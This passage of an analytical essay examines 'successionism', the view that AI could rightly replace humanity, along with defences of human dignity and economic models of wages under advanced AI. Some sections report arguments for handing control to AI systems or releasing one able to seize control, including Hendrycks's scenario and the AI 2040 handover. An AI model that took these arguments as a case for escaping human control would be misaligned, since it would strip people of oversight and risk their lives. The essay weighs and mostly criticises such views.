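Sigal Samuel attended one of Faggella's symposia, held in New York in September 2025, for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said AI could be just a tool for people, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in some sense because AI had learned from human writing.

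This is good evidence that some people in the industry sincerely hold the view, but the symposium was for people interested in it, and even they disagreed. Some wanted to enhance humans and others to replace them, and not everyone accepted the label "successionist". Vox also counts several prominent investors and executives as sympathetic, but the evidence for this is weaker. For example, the investor Garry Tan put "e/acc" in his social media profile, which may mean only that he wants technology to advance quickly.

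The best-known episode is a quarrel between Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to press reports quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Page called Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk answered that he was indeed "pro-human". Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". These are second-hand accounts of a private argument. They suggest that Page would have accepted digital successors, but not which kind, or whether he would have accepted human extinction as the price. (Whether it is a bias to favour humans is a separate question, about whose values a future should express.)

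Musk's position has become less clear. Quotewise records his early hope that humans are not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he said it was increasingly probable that they are. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. By April 2025, according to Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, he was saying that humanity increasingly appeared to be one, without expressing that hope. That July, Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk wanted to be there to see the outcome, whether good or bad for humanity.

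On 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collected some of the reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, also took him to mean that humanity was building its successor species.

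That is a natural reading, since a bootloader has little left to do once the main program is running. But Musk didn't say that people should disappear, and machines could travel to the stars while humans stayed on Earth. He was also replying to a post about when he had started to use the term "SI", for superintelligence, which makes it unlikely that he meant to set out a moral philosophy. His tone has clearly changed, though it is less clear that his views have. He used to describe the bootloader idea as something to hope against, and now he describes how it could succeed.

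### Would the machines feel anything?

If digital minds have no experiences, replacing people with them could leave a universe without happiness. Astral Codex Ten says that it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared forever, and that consciousness may accompany only a few kinds of information processing. Nobody has a test that could settle whether today's AI systems are conscious, let alone future ones.

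A utilitarian might reply that certainty is unnecessary. On the island, the energy that supports one person supports a hundred digital minds that together have 200 times her welfare. Even if there were only a 1% chance that they felt anything, their expected welfare would be twice hers. But a commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, another Effective Altruism Forum discussion, pointed out that a mind that can feel can also suffer. If suffering were as likely as happiness, and as intense, the expected welfare would be zero. The utilitarian therefore needs evidence that the minds would be happy, in addition to a small chance that they are conscious.

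Shulman and Bostrom mention another way to avoid the question of whether machines are conscious. Some theories say that a life goes well when its preferences are satisfied, and a machine could perhaps have preferences without being conscious. Engineers could then create welfare with very few resources. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. This is the easiest way to avoid the question, but it leads to the least attractive successors. Few people would give up a village for a warehouse of such minds, however many there were, and some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences for that sort of reason.

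### Would anyone build the successor described?

Successionists usually describe a wise or blissful successor, but any real successor will be one of the systems that companies and governments build. Astral Codex Ten contrasts two possibilities. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art, argue about politics and remember humans fondly. In the other, a machine with no inner life kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. A supporter of the first future has no reason to welcome the second. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* argued that successionists therefore still have to solve the alignment problem, because a machine with arbitrary goals would not maximize anyone's well-being. Another replied that such a machine might do so if its goal happened to be its own well-being, which is possible but can't be relied on.

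Economic competition widens the gap. Shulman and Bostrom warn that companies might keep producing digital workers until their wages barely covered the cost of running them, and delete older minds whenever a newer version was more productive. This could create an enormous number of short lives. The incentives that make people economically dispensable would then apply to their successors too, and those incentives don't favour happy minds over efficient ones.

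Faggella can accept all this, since he wants only a worthy successor. But people would have to recognize worthiness in a mind much cleverer than their own, and they may not get a second chance if they are wrong. For Verdon, a ruthless successor might be good enough if more intelligence is what matters. The objection fails against that view, but only because the view leaves out most of what made succession sound attractive.

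How the successor takes over also matters. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced and presumably conscious, yet almost everyone would want to stop them. Alexander thinks this has more to do with rights than with species, because a being willing to kill us for our land is less superior than it thinks. He would be readier to accept a successor that did not use force. Ruling out force would rule out a massacre, but a peaceful handover would be harder to judge if people agreed to it only because they had no bargaining power left.

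### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues that the utilitarian version of this case is the most dangerous because it sounds kind. He thinks an engineer will alarm her colleagues if she says the fittest should win, but not if she talks about the welfare of future minds. He cites an informal estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because it would be fitter.

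His charge doesn't depend on anyone wanting human extinction, and he concedes that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse it. He thinks they may hope for something like Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, in which humans keep a small share of the future. But nobody can control the outcome that precisely. If voters decided to keep humans in charge of everything, a utilitarian at an AI company might believe that this would deprive future minds of an enormous amount of welfare, and might be tempted to release a system that could take control, even at some risk to human survival.

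The island shows why the temptation is real for a strict utilitarian. Suppose keeping the islanders in charge guaranteed their safety but halved the number of digital minds, while handing over control carried a 10% chance that everyone, human and digital, would die. With the larger power station, the safe choice yields about 1 billion units of welfare and the gamble an expected 1.8 billion. She would take the gamble. (These numbers are invented too.)

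Hendrycks has much less evidence that anyone at an AI company reasons this way. He points to friendships, marriages and a shared house that connect senior staff, especially at Anthropic, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Those ties don't show what anyone would do in his scenario. His clearest example of someone who favours a handover is the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for giving control to "philosophically reflective AIs". But Adelstein has worked at a think tank, not an AI company. Hendrycks also quotes Tom Davidson's claim that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

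Commenters in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* replied that effective altruists are unusually worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian who doubts that AI systems would be happy has good reason to keep humans in control. They also complained that Hendrycks treats impartial concern as wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes. One of them noted that slave owners would have disliked the conclusions of impartial concern too. Hendrycks could answer that his point is partly about democracy, because a few employees should not gamble with everyone's lives on a theory that most people reject, and this would hold even if the theory were true. That answer is harder to reconcile with his suggestion that the government should block utilitarian influence inside AI companies, since that would make a person's moral philosophy a matter for the state.

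As an alternative, he offers Eigenism, the theory that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. It would let people put humanity first without denying that AI systems matter. But Shulman and Bostrom had already noticed that appeals to connection face a problem, because digital minds may become our advisers, colleagues and assistants. Someone might well have closer ties to the assistant she talks to every day than to a stranger on another continent, and under a morality based on connection she should then put the assistant first.

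## The case that human worth does not rest on usefulness

One tradition holds that every person matters for her own sake, whatever she produces and whoever knows her. On this view, someone who loses her job to a machine loses her wage, but her worth doesn't change. The tradition is older than the view that people deserve care in proportion to their connections, under which a stranger with few connections can expect little. Some writers also complain that people in the AI industry already describe human beings as if they were inferior machines.

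### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant gave this tradition its best-known formula in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that a thing has a price if something else can replace it as its equivalent, and a dignity if nothing can. A friend who loses your umbrella can make up for it by buying you another. If a hospital's mistake kills your brother, a court may award you money, but neither the money nor a kinder and funnier brother would make up for his death.

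Kant held that skill and diligence at work have a market price, but he based a person's dignity on her capacity to act on moral principles. On his view, a translator would therefore keep her dignity even if AI made her skill almost worthless to employers.

The distinction also rules out the exchange at the centre of the utilitarian case for succession. On the island, the energy one person uses could support 100 digital minds with 200 times her welfare, so in the utilitarian calculation those minds count for more than she does. Kant ascribed dignity to every rational being, though, not to humans as such. A machine that really could act on moral principles would therefore have dignity too, and nobody could trade either life for the other.

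One problem with his view is that the capacity to act on principle is itself an ability, which a newborn baby does not yet have and the retired bus driver could lose to dementia. Modern human rights avoid this problem by resting on membership. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, ascribes dignity and rights to "all members of the human family". That membership does not depend on ability, so people would keep it however capable machines became.

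But membership needs its own justification, and the Declaration gives very little. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's preparatory discussions, reported that people with opposed beliefs could agree on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

### The religious version

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two Vatican departments, warns that comparing human and artificial intelligence too closely encourages people to value each other by the work they can do. It argues that a person's worth comes from God, who made people in his image, and that an unborn child, an unconscious patient and an old person in pain all have that worth in full.

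*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, traces the mistake of valuing people for their usefulness to the word "intelligence". In AI research the word refers to success at tasks. Under the Turing test, for example, a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. *Antiqua et Nova* says that human intelligence involves the whole person, including her body, her feelings and her relationships. A friend shows this intelligence by knowing the right thing to say, and people can also learn from an illness or a sunset.

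The note weakens its case by dwelling on what machines cannot do, such as feel empathy or, at present, exercise moral discernment. If human worth does not depend on skills, this defence is unnecessary, and it gets weaker whenever a machine acquires one of those skills. The argument that humans are made in God's image does not have that problem, but it persuades only people who believe in God. The Vatican offers human rights as common ground with everyone else.

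The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope's first encyclical (a formal letter to the Church), is about AI. He signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the workers of the industrial revolution. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), describes Christianity's most original contribution to the debate as the conviction that people "always transcend the sum of their achievements".

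### Being worth something and being thought so

Kant and the popes argue that human worth doesn't depend on usefulness, but even if they are right, people could still come to regard others as dispensable. A person with inalienable dignity may still go hungry because nobody acts on it. If Kant was right, the officials in the finance ministry wrong the town when they neglect it, but that doesn't make them any less likely to do so. His argument makes neglect less likely only if enough people believe it firmly enough to act on it when that means giving something up. Something else would have to sustain that belief once people were no longer useful.

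The law gives this view its most definite support, because judges can enforce it against a government that would rather save the money. Germany's constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. In 2010 the country's Constitutional Court relied on that clause when it ruled that everyone in need has a right to a minimum income, enough to live on and to take some part in social life. Two years later it ruled that the benefits for asylum seekers were too low. Asylum seekers could not vote, and the law barred new arrivals from working, so the government had little to gain from paying them more.

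But rulings like these set only a minimum. A court might stop the finance ministry from closing the town's last school, but it would probably not make the ministry rebuild the school instead of building a power station. Judges also rely on officials to carry out their decisions, and a government that had replaced those officials with machines might find it easier to ignore the judges.

Religious institutions are less exposed to competition than companies. The Catholic Church ran hospitals for the poor long before industrial states wanted healthy workers, and it does not need them to make a profit. But a church needs members and their money, and attendance has been falling for decades in many of the rich countries where AI is spreading fastest. Believers have also disagreed, sometimes violently, about whom their faith requires them to care for.

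Of the reasons to value people apart from their usefulness, family affection depends least on theory. Parents love a baby who can do nothing for them, and many people nurse a mother or father who no longer recognizes them. This affection may help explain why children in industrial countries gained protection as they lost their economic use. But it is partial. A father's love for his own daughter gives him no reason to fund a school in a town where he knows nobody. Family affection would protect strangers only if people who feared for their own relatives supported rules that covered everyone.

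The Vatican fears that machines could weaken even these ties. Children who treat a chatbot as a person may carry the habits they form with it into their dealings with people, and come to see a teacher as a dispenser of information. This is a psychological conjecture that experiments could support or undermine.

### Professed and breached

People have professed a belief in human dignity for centuries while ignoring it. Britain, France and Belgium voted for the Universal Declaration in 1948 while ruling colonies whose inhabitants lacked many of the rights it listed. The United States voted for it while its southern states kept most Black citizens from the polls.

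Kant, the philosopher most associated with dignity, ranked human races, and in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he denied the vote to servants, apprentices and all women on the grounds that they depended on other people for their living. He thought they were still free and equal as human beings. If a whole country lived on payments from AI taxes, his rule would leave hardly anyone with a vote. Such political exclusion of economically dependent people is a large part of what Drago and Laine fear.

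A norm can still have some force when people breach it. Opponents of colonial rule and segregation quoted such declarations back at the governments that had signed them, and the embarrassment helped their cause. They usually had other means of pressure too. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, for example, made up most of the bus company's passengers when they boycotted the city's buses in 1955 and 1956. In the future Tristan Harris describes, people would have the declarations but few other means of pressure.

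The German asylum seekers come closer to that situation, since they had almost no leverage of their own. But they won in a country where most people still worked, paid taxes and voted, and where many cared about the constitution. The case is good evidence that a norm can protect a powerless minority, but much weaker evidence that it could protect a powerless majority.

### "Superhuman" machines

The words people use about AI may already be eroding the norm that human worth does not rest on usefulness. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". She thinks it belongs to an ideology that devalues human agency and blurs the difference between conscious minds and the tools built to mirror them.

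Calling a machine superhuman means putting machines and people on the same scale, usually performance at tasks. On that scale, a person appears as a slower and less accurate problem-solver. The scale leaves out her capacity to feel pain or love, to reflect on herself or to care about what is right. People who often hear the comparison may forget that it omits these things. The AI industry can define its goal in the same way. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

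At a conference in September 2023, Vallor raised her objection with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. She asked him how a system without empathy or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She shares his concern about unpredictable AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, but thinks he can warn people about it without using the word "superhuman."

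Bengio's defenders could say that "superhuman" just means "better than any human at this task". A crane has superhuman strength, and people don't feel diminished by it. Vallor's best answer is that some people expect AI to replace an entire person, which nobody expects of a crane.

She also says that an AI tool is "dark inside", with no experience at all. That is harder to establish than she suggests, because nobody has a test for experience. But her complaint doesn't depend on this claim, because a score on a set of tasks would be a poor description of a human being even if a machine could feel something.

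### What the builders believe

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, is troubled more by the beliefs of the people around AI than by their vocabulary. Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a family of movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose followers often hope for a future of digital minds in space. According to Torres, almost none of the about 8.3 billion people on Earth want superintelligent AI to take over, but a tiny community with enormous influence does.

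This would be a much shorter route to dispensability than the one Drago and Laine describe. If a few people controlled the technology and wanted machines to run the world, their beliefs would be enough, even if most people went on valuing each other as much as ever.

The main example is *AI 2040*, a scenario whose co-author Daniel Kokotajlo describes people willingly handing power to virtuous AI systems, which then build a utopia. Torres objects that this would be a future "for" people rather than "with" them, because people would have nothing left to do once they had built the machines. The example fits only part of the worry. People would be economically and politically dispensable, but not morally, because the machines would still look after them for their own sake.

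Torres overstates the case by calling the blogger Scott Alexander a "pro-extinctionist". Alexander has written that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to a permanent childhood or an early grave, but in Torres's own summary, the AI would transform only those who want it. A person can hope for that and still think that people matter.

The point about consent is stronger. Jacob Coxon, who recently resigned from Anthropic, suggested in an interview with the comedian Jon Stewart that people would come to accept this view. Stewart disagreed. Even if Coxon is right, predicting that people would agree later is no substitute for asking them now.

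Public, a partisan newsletter hostile to environmentalism, makes a similar accusation from a different political direction. It accuses Anthropic's leaders of humanizing AI while dehumanizing people. It cites chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that, if current trends continue, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years, and an employee's assurance that work will remain in gardening, hospitality and personal care, which she called "relational jobs". Part of the newsletter's explanation, which is close to Tristan Harris's, is that investors have to believe AI can replace workers.

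That may explain why the company would exaggerate. Amodei's forecast that machines will outperform people may be wrong, or right and frightening, but it degrades people only if their worth depends on their performance, and Kant and the Vatican both deny that it does.

### Altman on the energy it takes to "train a human"

Tristan Harris's anecdote about Sam Altman is a useful test because Altman's words are on record. He spoke in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at an event that *The Indian Express* hosted during the India AI Impact Summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, quotes him as saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." Altman explained that a person needs about 20 years of life, and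 all the food eaten in that time, to get smart. He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Some of the audience laughed.

He spoke of "training" a human, though Harris's version has "growing". "Training" suits Vallor's argument better because it is the industry's word for making a model.

Altman's remark was about how to compare the energy use of AI and people. Just before it, according to Business Today's *It takes a lot of energy to train a human too* (2026), he called it unfair to compare the energy needed to train an AI model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He wanted to compare the energy each uses per answer once the model is trained, and thought AI had probably caught up with people on that measure. He also said that concern about AI's electricity use was fair, and that the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar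 power.

The arithmetic supports him, at least roughly. In June 2025 he put a ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. A human body at rest runs on about 100 watts, so it uses that much energy in 12 seconds, and few people can answer a hard question so quickly. (The figure is OpenAI's own, it predates GPT-5, and some queries need far more.)

A person's body uses energy whether or not she answers questions, and she does not live or grow up in order to answer them. The food she eats in her first 20 years counts as energy used to train her only if the purpose of her childhood was to produce the abilities she has at the end of it.

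In *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity*, Wong (2026) argues that anyone who likens raising a child to developing a product has lost touch with what it means to be human. To "train a human", he writes, is to live a life, which includes struggling, risking failure and sometimes wandering about in search of beauty. Wong describes well what the comparison leaves out, but we can learn less from his description about Altman, who was defending his company's use of electricity and said nothing about what a child is worth.

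### Whether the talk changes anything

Even contemptuous talk may not affect how people behave. Surgeons can make grim jokes about their patients and still operate with great care. Altman's remark drew criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates as well as from Wong, which suggests that many people still hold the norm he seemed to violate. To show that such talk does harm, Vallor and Torres would need evidence that it changes decisions, such as which patients a hospital treats or which schools a ministry funds, and neither the word "superhuman" nor the joke about food is evidence of that.

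Talk could have a slower effect by changing the reasons people give for looking after each other. When the economist Theodore Schultz argued in 1961 that education was an investment in "human capital", he acknowledged that the idea would offend some people because it seemed to reduce human beings to something like property. The phrase has since helped schools a good deal by giving education ministers an argument that finance ministers respected. But that argument holds only while education brings an economic return. An official who has spent twenty years defending a town's schools as a good investment will have little to say when they stop being one, even if she cares about the pupils as much as ever. She would have to tell her colleagues that the children matter whether or not anyone will ever hire them, and by then that might sound strange in a budget meeting.

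## Whether human work would keep its price

An official can defend a town's schools as a good investment for as long as employers pay well for what pupils learn. People become economically dispensable only if employers stop needing their work. Trade theory suggests that people could nearly always find something useful to do alongside more capable machines, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage.

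### Some work, at some wage

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained why two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. The same reasoning applies to people and machines. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or mend 10 chairs in an hour, while Maria can write one report or mend one chair. The machine's owner gives up ten reports for every chair it mends, while Maria gives up only one. The owner therefore does better to use the machine for reports and get mended chairs from Maria for fewer than ten reports each. Maria has a *comparative advantage* in mending chairs because she gives up less to mend one, even though the machine is faster at both jobs.

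The argument works only while machine time is scarce, and it doesn't guarantee Maria any minimum pay. If the machine rents for $2 an hour, it can mend a chair for 20 cents, so nobody will pay her more than 20 cents for the hour she takes to mend one. An employer also has to supervise her, and if that costs more than 20 cents an hour, he would turn her down even if she worked for nothing. Farm horses were in a similar position in the twentieth century. They could still pull a cart after farmers bought tractors, but their work was often worth less than their feed.

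Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a common comparison between how a superintelligence would relate to people and how people relate to ants. People don't hire ants, because instructing them would be far more trouble than the work is worth. This counts against the argument some make that a superintelligence could still gain from trading with people because it has other uses for its time.

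Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, argues that land was the scarce input before the industrial revolution, and population growth pushed pay down to what people needed to survive. Industry then made labour the scarce input, and average pay rose to about twenty times that level. He sees no reason why labour should keep this special position once machines can do the same work.

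### Bottleneck and supplementary work

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, presents a fuller model. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) He assumes that machines will be able to do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit.

Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of it or its price rises without limit. Producing food and energy, moving goods, advancing science and defending a country are probable examples. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can grow indefinitely while its amount stays the same and its price stays moderate. He suggests that crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges are supplementary, and that academic economics may be too.

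In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people drove lorries and machines did everything else, factories would make more and more goods as computing power grew, but the number of drivers would stay the same. Eventually an extra delivery would be worth more than anything else the chips could produce, and their owners would put some of them to work driving. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. Restrepo points out that it doesn't require both sides to specialize, and that a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

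Before this change, people and machines make each other more productive, so a worker with better machines earns more. Afterwards they simply add to each other. If all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's long-run formula is:

*Y = A × (Q + H)*

*Y* is total output, *Q* is the amount of computing power, *H* is the amount needed to replace all human work, and *A* is what one unit of computing power produces. A worker adds only as much output as the computing power needed to replace her would, so her wage equals the value of that output.

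People may continue to do supplementary work, but its pay has the same ceiling. If a potter earned more than the cost of a machine that could replace her, someone would use the machine. Her job survives because enough people want to be potters that the pay stays below that cost.

### What a two-dollar chip does to a wage

Suppose a chip that rents for $2 an hour can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work in an hour, just as well as she can. An employer will rent the chip rather than pay her more than $2 an hour, so that is the ceiling on her pay for this work, however long she trained. If the rent halves, or better software lets the chip do the same work in half an hour, her ceiling falls to $1.

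If chips are scarce, the ceiling on human wages rises. Drug companies and armies might bid up the rent on the chips needed to do a bookkeeper's job to $50 an hour. An employer would then rather pay a human bookkeeper $30 an hour, even though a machine could do the work.

Her standard of living also depends on what a dollar buys. If the chips halve the price of food, housing and medicine too, she is as well off on $1 as she was on $2. In Restrepo's model, the real value of computing power eventually levels off, because a unit of it can always produce a certain amount of goods. Her real wage therefore levels off above zero.

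As chips multiply, labour's share of income falls towards zero even if wages hold steady. Suppose 100 people and 100 chips each earn $2 an hour, so people receive half of all income. If the number of chips grows to 9,900, people still earn $2 an hour each, but together they receive only 1% of the total. At 999,900 chips they receive 0.01%, and nearly all the rest goes to whoever owns the chips. A government that taxed income would then get almost none of its revenue from wages, which is how the intelligence curse begins.

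Restrepo compares computers with brains, citing estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, and that their total might one day reach 10⁵⁴. On these figures, eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers, so a collapse in labour's share of income looks distant. But a program can keep accounts without imitating a whole brain. The ceiling on a bookkeeper's wage depends on how much computing the accounts require, and it could be far lower than the comparison with brains suggests.

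### Could people fall back on serving each other?

Restrepo also finds that total wages would never be lower than before the machines arrived. If they were, workers could set up a zone without AI and live as they used to. The bookkeeper would do a baker's accounts and buy bread from her, whatever chips cost. In a competitive economy, workers as a group must therefore earn at least what they could in such a zone. If so, a $2 ceiling could not make workers as a whole poorer, since they would accept it only if $2 bought at least as much as they could get from each other.

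But the baker needs a shop, flour and electricity, and the owner of a data centre may outbid her for land and power. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if the economy depends on other finite resources. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy in which 10% of income goes to a resource in fixed supply. Wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even though machines never take over every task.

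Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of energy and land. He adds that even if it did not, the total of wages and returns on land would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. This is true of people as a whole, but rising rents would make a tenant who owns no land poorer. The disagreement is therefore partly about ownership, as it was when Kulveit and colleagues doubted that shares would protect people who earn no wages.

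Some workers would lose pay even if total pay rose. When computing power is scarce, machines take over a profession's tasks gradually, and workers have time to move to other professions. When computing power is plentiful and software is the obstacle, the change can be sudden. As soon as a program can do the last task that kept a profession's work scarce, pay in that profession drops to the cost of the computing power needed to do the work.

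### Is there work that machines could never take over?

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption by making at least one essential physical task impossible to automate. In the simplest version of the model, if physical work as a whole accounts for, say, 30% of the value of output, workers keep receiving 30% of income however many chips there are. Their work becomes the bottleneck, and their wages grow with the economy.

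*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting bottleneck is the need for people to check what machines have done and take responsibility for it. Without these people, AI agents would produce large amounts of work that looks useful but isn't.

Both replies could be right for decades. Plumbing is hard for robots, and someone has to notice when an AI system has made up an invoice. But both replies depend on a limit to what machines can do, and Restrepo asks what happens when there is no limit. If a machine became better than people at checking invoices, employers would have the same reason to use it for that too. Legal responsibility might last longer as a reason to pay people, because a law can require a human signature whether or not the human adds anything, but their wages would then depend on a law that the legislature could repeal.

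### Would buyers pay extra for a person?

People might also keep their wages because buyers want a human to do the work. Buyers already pay this *human premium* for hand-knitted jumpers and live concerts. Restrepo doubts that it would last where a machine was much better. He asks whether a parent would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch. Hardly anyone would, but a family might still want a person to conduct a funeral, however well a machine could do it.

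In the newest experiment, *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,025 Americans for a small market in simple computer games, where buyers spent money from their own earnings. Human designers improved a basic game by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. For comparison, a language model sent the same agent a single instruction with no human help. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play the AI's games instead of the basic versions, and 37 cents to play the human designers' games. They would pay more for games by professionals from creative industries than for games by amateurs, but still less than for the AI's. Before seeing the AI's work, the professionals had expected buyers to pay 17 cents more for their games than for the AI's.

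Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know whether a person or an AI had designed each game and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

This is evidence against a premium for human work, but the test was limited. The human games were labeled as made by a designer working with an AI, so buyers were choosing between a person using AI and AI alone. Some may have wanted work with no AI in it. Buyers also played for only about a minute and knew nothing about the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that their result may not extend to star musicians and authors, or to cases where buyer and maker know each other.

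### What labels do to ratings

Earlier experiments mostly asked people to rate work, and labeling it as human usually raised the ratings. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated poems and stories lower when they believed that an AI had written them or had helped a human author. The average penalty was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Neither humanizing the AI nor describing the work as a collaboration reliably reduced the penalty.

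*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that people favoured literary passages labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points, a small effect by statistical standards. AI models acting as judges favoured them by 34.3 points. The models may have learned this bias from human writing.

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments on pictures, with 2,965 participants. In the first, 119 people rated 28 images, half of them randomly labelled "AI-made". The label lowered ratings only slightly, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The standardized effect was *d* = 0.51, which would usually count as medium, but this figure divides the average gap by how much the gap varied between people. It therefore mostly reflects how consistently people marked down the images labelled as AI-made, rather than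 how much.

Estimates of monetary value fell further, though nobody had to buy anything. In the fourth experiment, people thought a painting was worth about $148 with a human label and $112 with an AI label. In the sixth, the AI label cut the estimate by 62%.

Survey answers like these can exaggerate what people would spend. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but saying so sounds generous and didn't require them to spend anything. Buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's market, who had real money at stake, paid no such premium. The preference may also be weakening. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, which pools dozens of studies, found that the bias varies with age and suggests that a generational shift may explain this. It also found that labeling a picture as AI-made reduces the meaning people see in it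 more than it reduces their liking for it.

### Empathy

Human replies to people in distress seem more likely to earn a premium, because those people may want somebody to care. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described emotional situations and received replies written by AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants rated replies labeled as human lower if they suspected AI had been involved.

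Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found the opposite in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Their 556 participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including some by trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written them. The two findings are compatible. Rubin and colleagues changed only the label, whereas Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, and the AI's texts may have been good enough to outweigh the penalty for the AI label. Ovsyannikova's participants were also judging replies to other people's troubles and did not need comfort themselves.

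Whether human work earns a premium would depend on what people choose, and the evidence on this is more favourable to humans. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people preferred to hear from a human even though they rated the AI's replies higher. A lonely person might have good reason for that choice, because a well-written reply from a machine doesn't mean that anyone has thought about her. But the replies in the study were free, and she might choose differently between a free chatbot and a therapist at $150 an hour.

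### Can buyers tell who made it?

To earn a premium, a human maker also has to convince buyers that a human made the work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite, and this was true of AI pictures as well as human ones. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% of the favourites were AI-made.

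A seller could collect the premium for human art by passing off AI pictures as human work, and better AI pictures would make buyers easier to fool. If this became common, buyers would stop paying extra for a claim they could not check, and honest artists would lose the premium too. A trusted certificate might help, as it does for organic food. Live performance solves the problem more simply, because the audience can see who is playing.

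### What happens to creators when AI output floods a market

Freelance work gives an early indication of AI's effect on earnings. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied a large online labour market after the release of ChatGPT. Freelancers in the most exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, lost about 2% of their monthly jobs and about 5% of their monthly earnings. Earnings fell further than jobs, so these freelancers probably also earned less per job. A strong record did not protect freelancers, and the best may have lost more than the others. These effects are modest, but the study covers the first months after the release, and the technology has improved greatly since then.

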